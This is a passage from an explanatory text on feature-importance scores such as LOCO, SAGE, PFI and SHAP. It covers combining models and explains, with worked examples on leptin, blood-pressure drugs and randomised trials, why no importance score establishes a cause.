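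Nobody knows the true scores here, so the main evidence that the combined model's scores are better is that the extra proteins are biologically plausible. The single models were rather weak, which favours combining. The initial selection would have removed any protein that, like one of the coins, is informative only together with another.

For learning about the world, combining models before computing importance scores seems to be the better default for LOCO and SAGE. Combining hides how much the individual models disagree, so the spread of their scores is still worth reporting. It doesn't help an auditor of a single deployed model, because the combined model is not the one being audited.

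### Why no score establishes a cause

Leptin predicts body mass index very well, but fat cells produce leptin, so its importance score must partly reflect the effect of body fat on leptin. Neither LOCO nor any other score described so far shows whether a protein causes weight gain or increases because of body fat.

An importance score does not show whether a feature causes the outcome or results from it. Suppose $X$ is standard normal and causes $Y$, with $Y = 0.8X$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.6. Suppose instead that $Y$ is standard normal and causes $X$, with $X = 0.8Y$ plus the same noise. Both cases produce the same joint distribution, so any model of $Y$ will perform identically in both, and $X$ will get the same PFI, SHAP or SAGE value. Yet setting $X$ to 2 raises the average of $Y$ to 1.6 in the first case and has no effect on $Y$ in the second. A better model or more data of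 the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

A feature can thus score high when it is only a symptom of a disease, and Ewald and colleagues remind doctors that treating symptoms does not treat the disease. A high score can also come from a hidden common cause or, as with breakfast and diabetes, from conditioning on a common effect.

A low score can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which $X$ affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug might prevent strokes only by lowering blood pressure. In a model that includes the patient's current blood pressure, the drug adds no information, so with ideal models its CFI and LOCO are zero even though the drug works.

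In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the drug by lottery, so nothing else about the patients can explain an association between the drug and strokes. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomised feature has no standalone information if and only if setting its value leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. The standalone association is therefore the one to examine in a trial, and added information can mislead if the other features include consequences of the treatment.

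Even this covers only the overall distribution. In the coin example, turning over one coin always reverses the outcome. But the overall distribution stays the same, because as many ones become zeros as zeros become ones. A treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally could also appear to have no effect.
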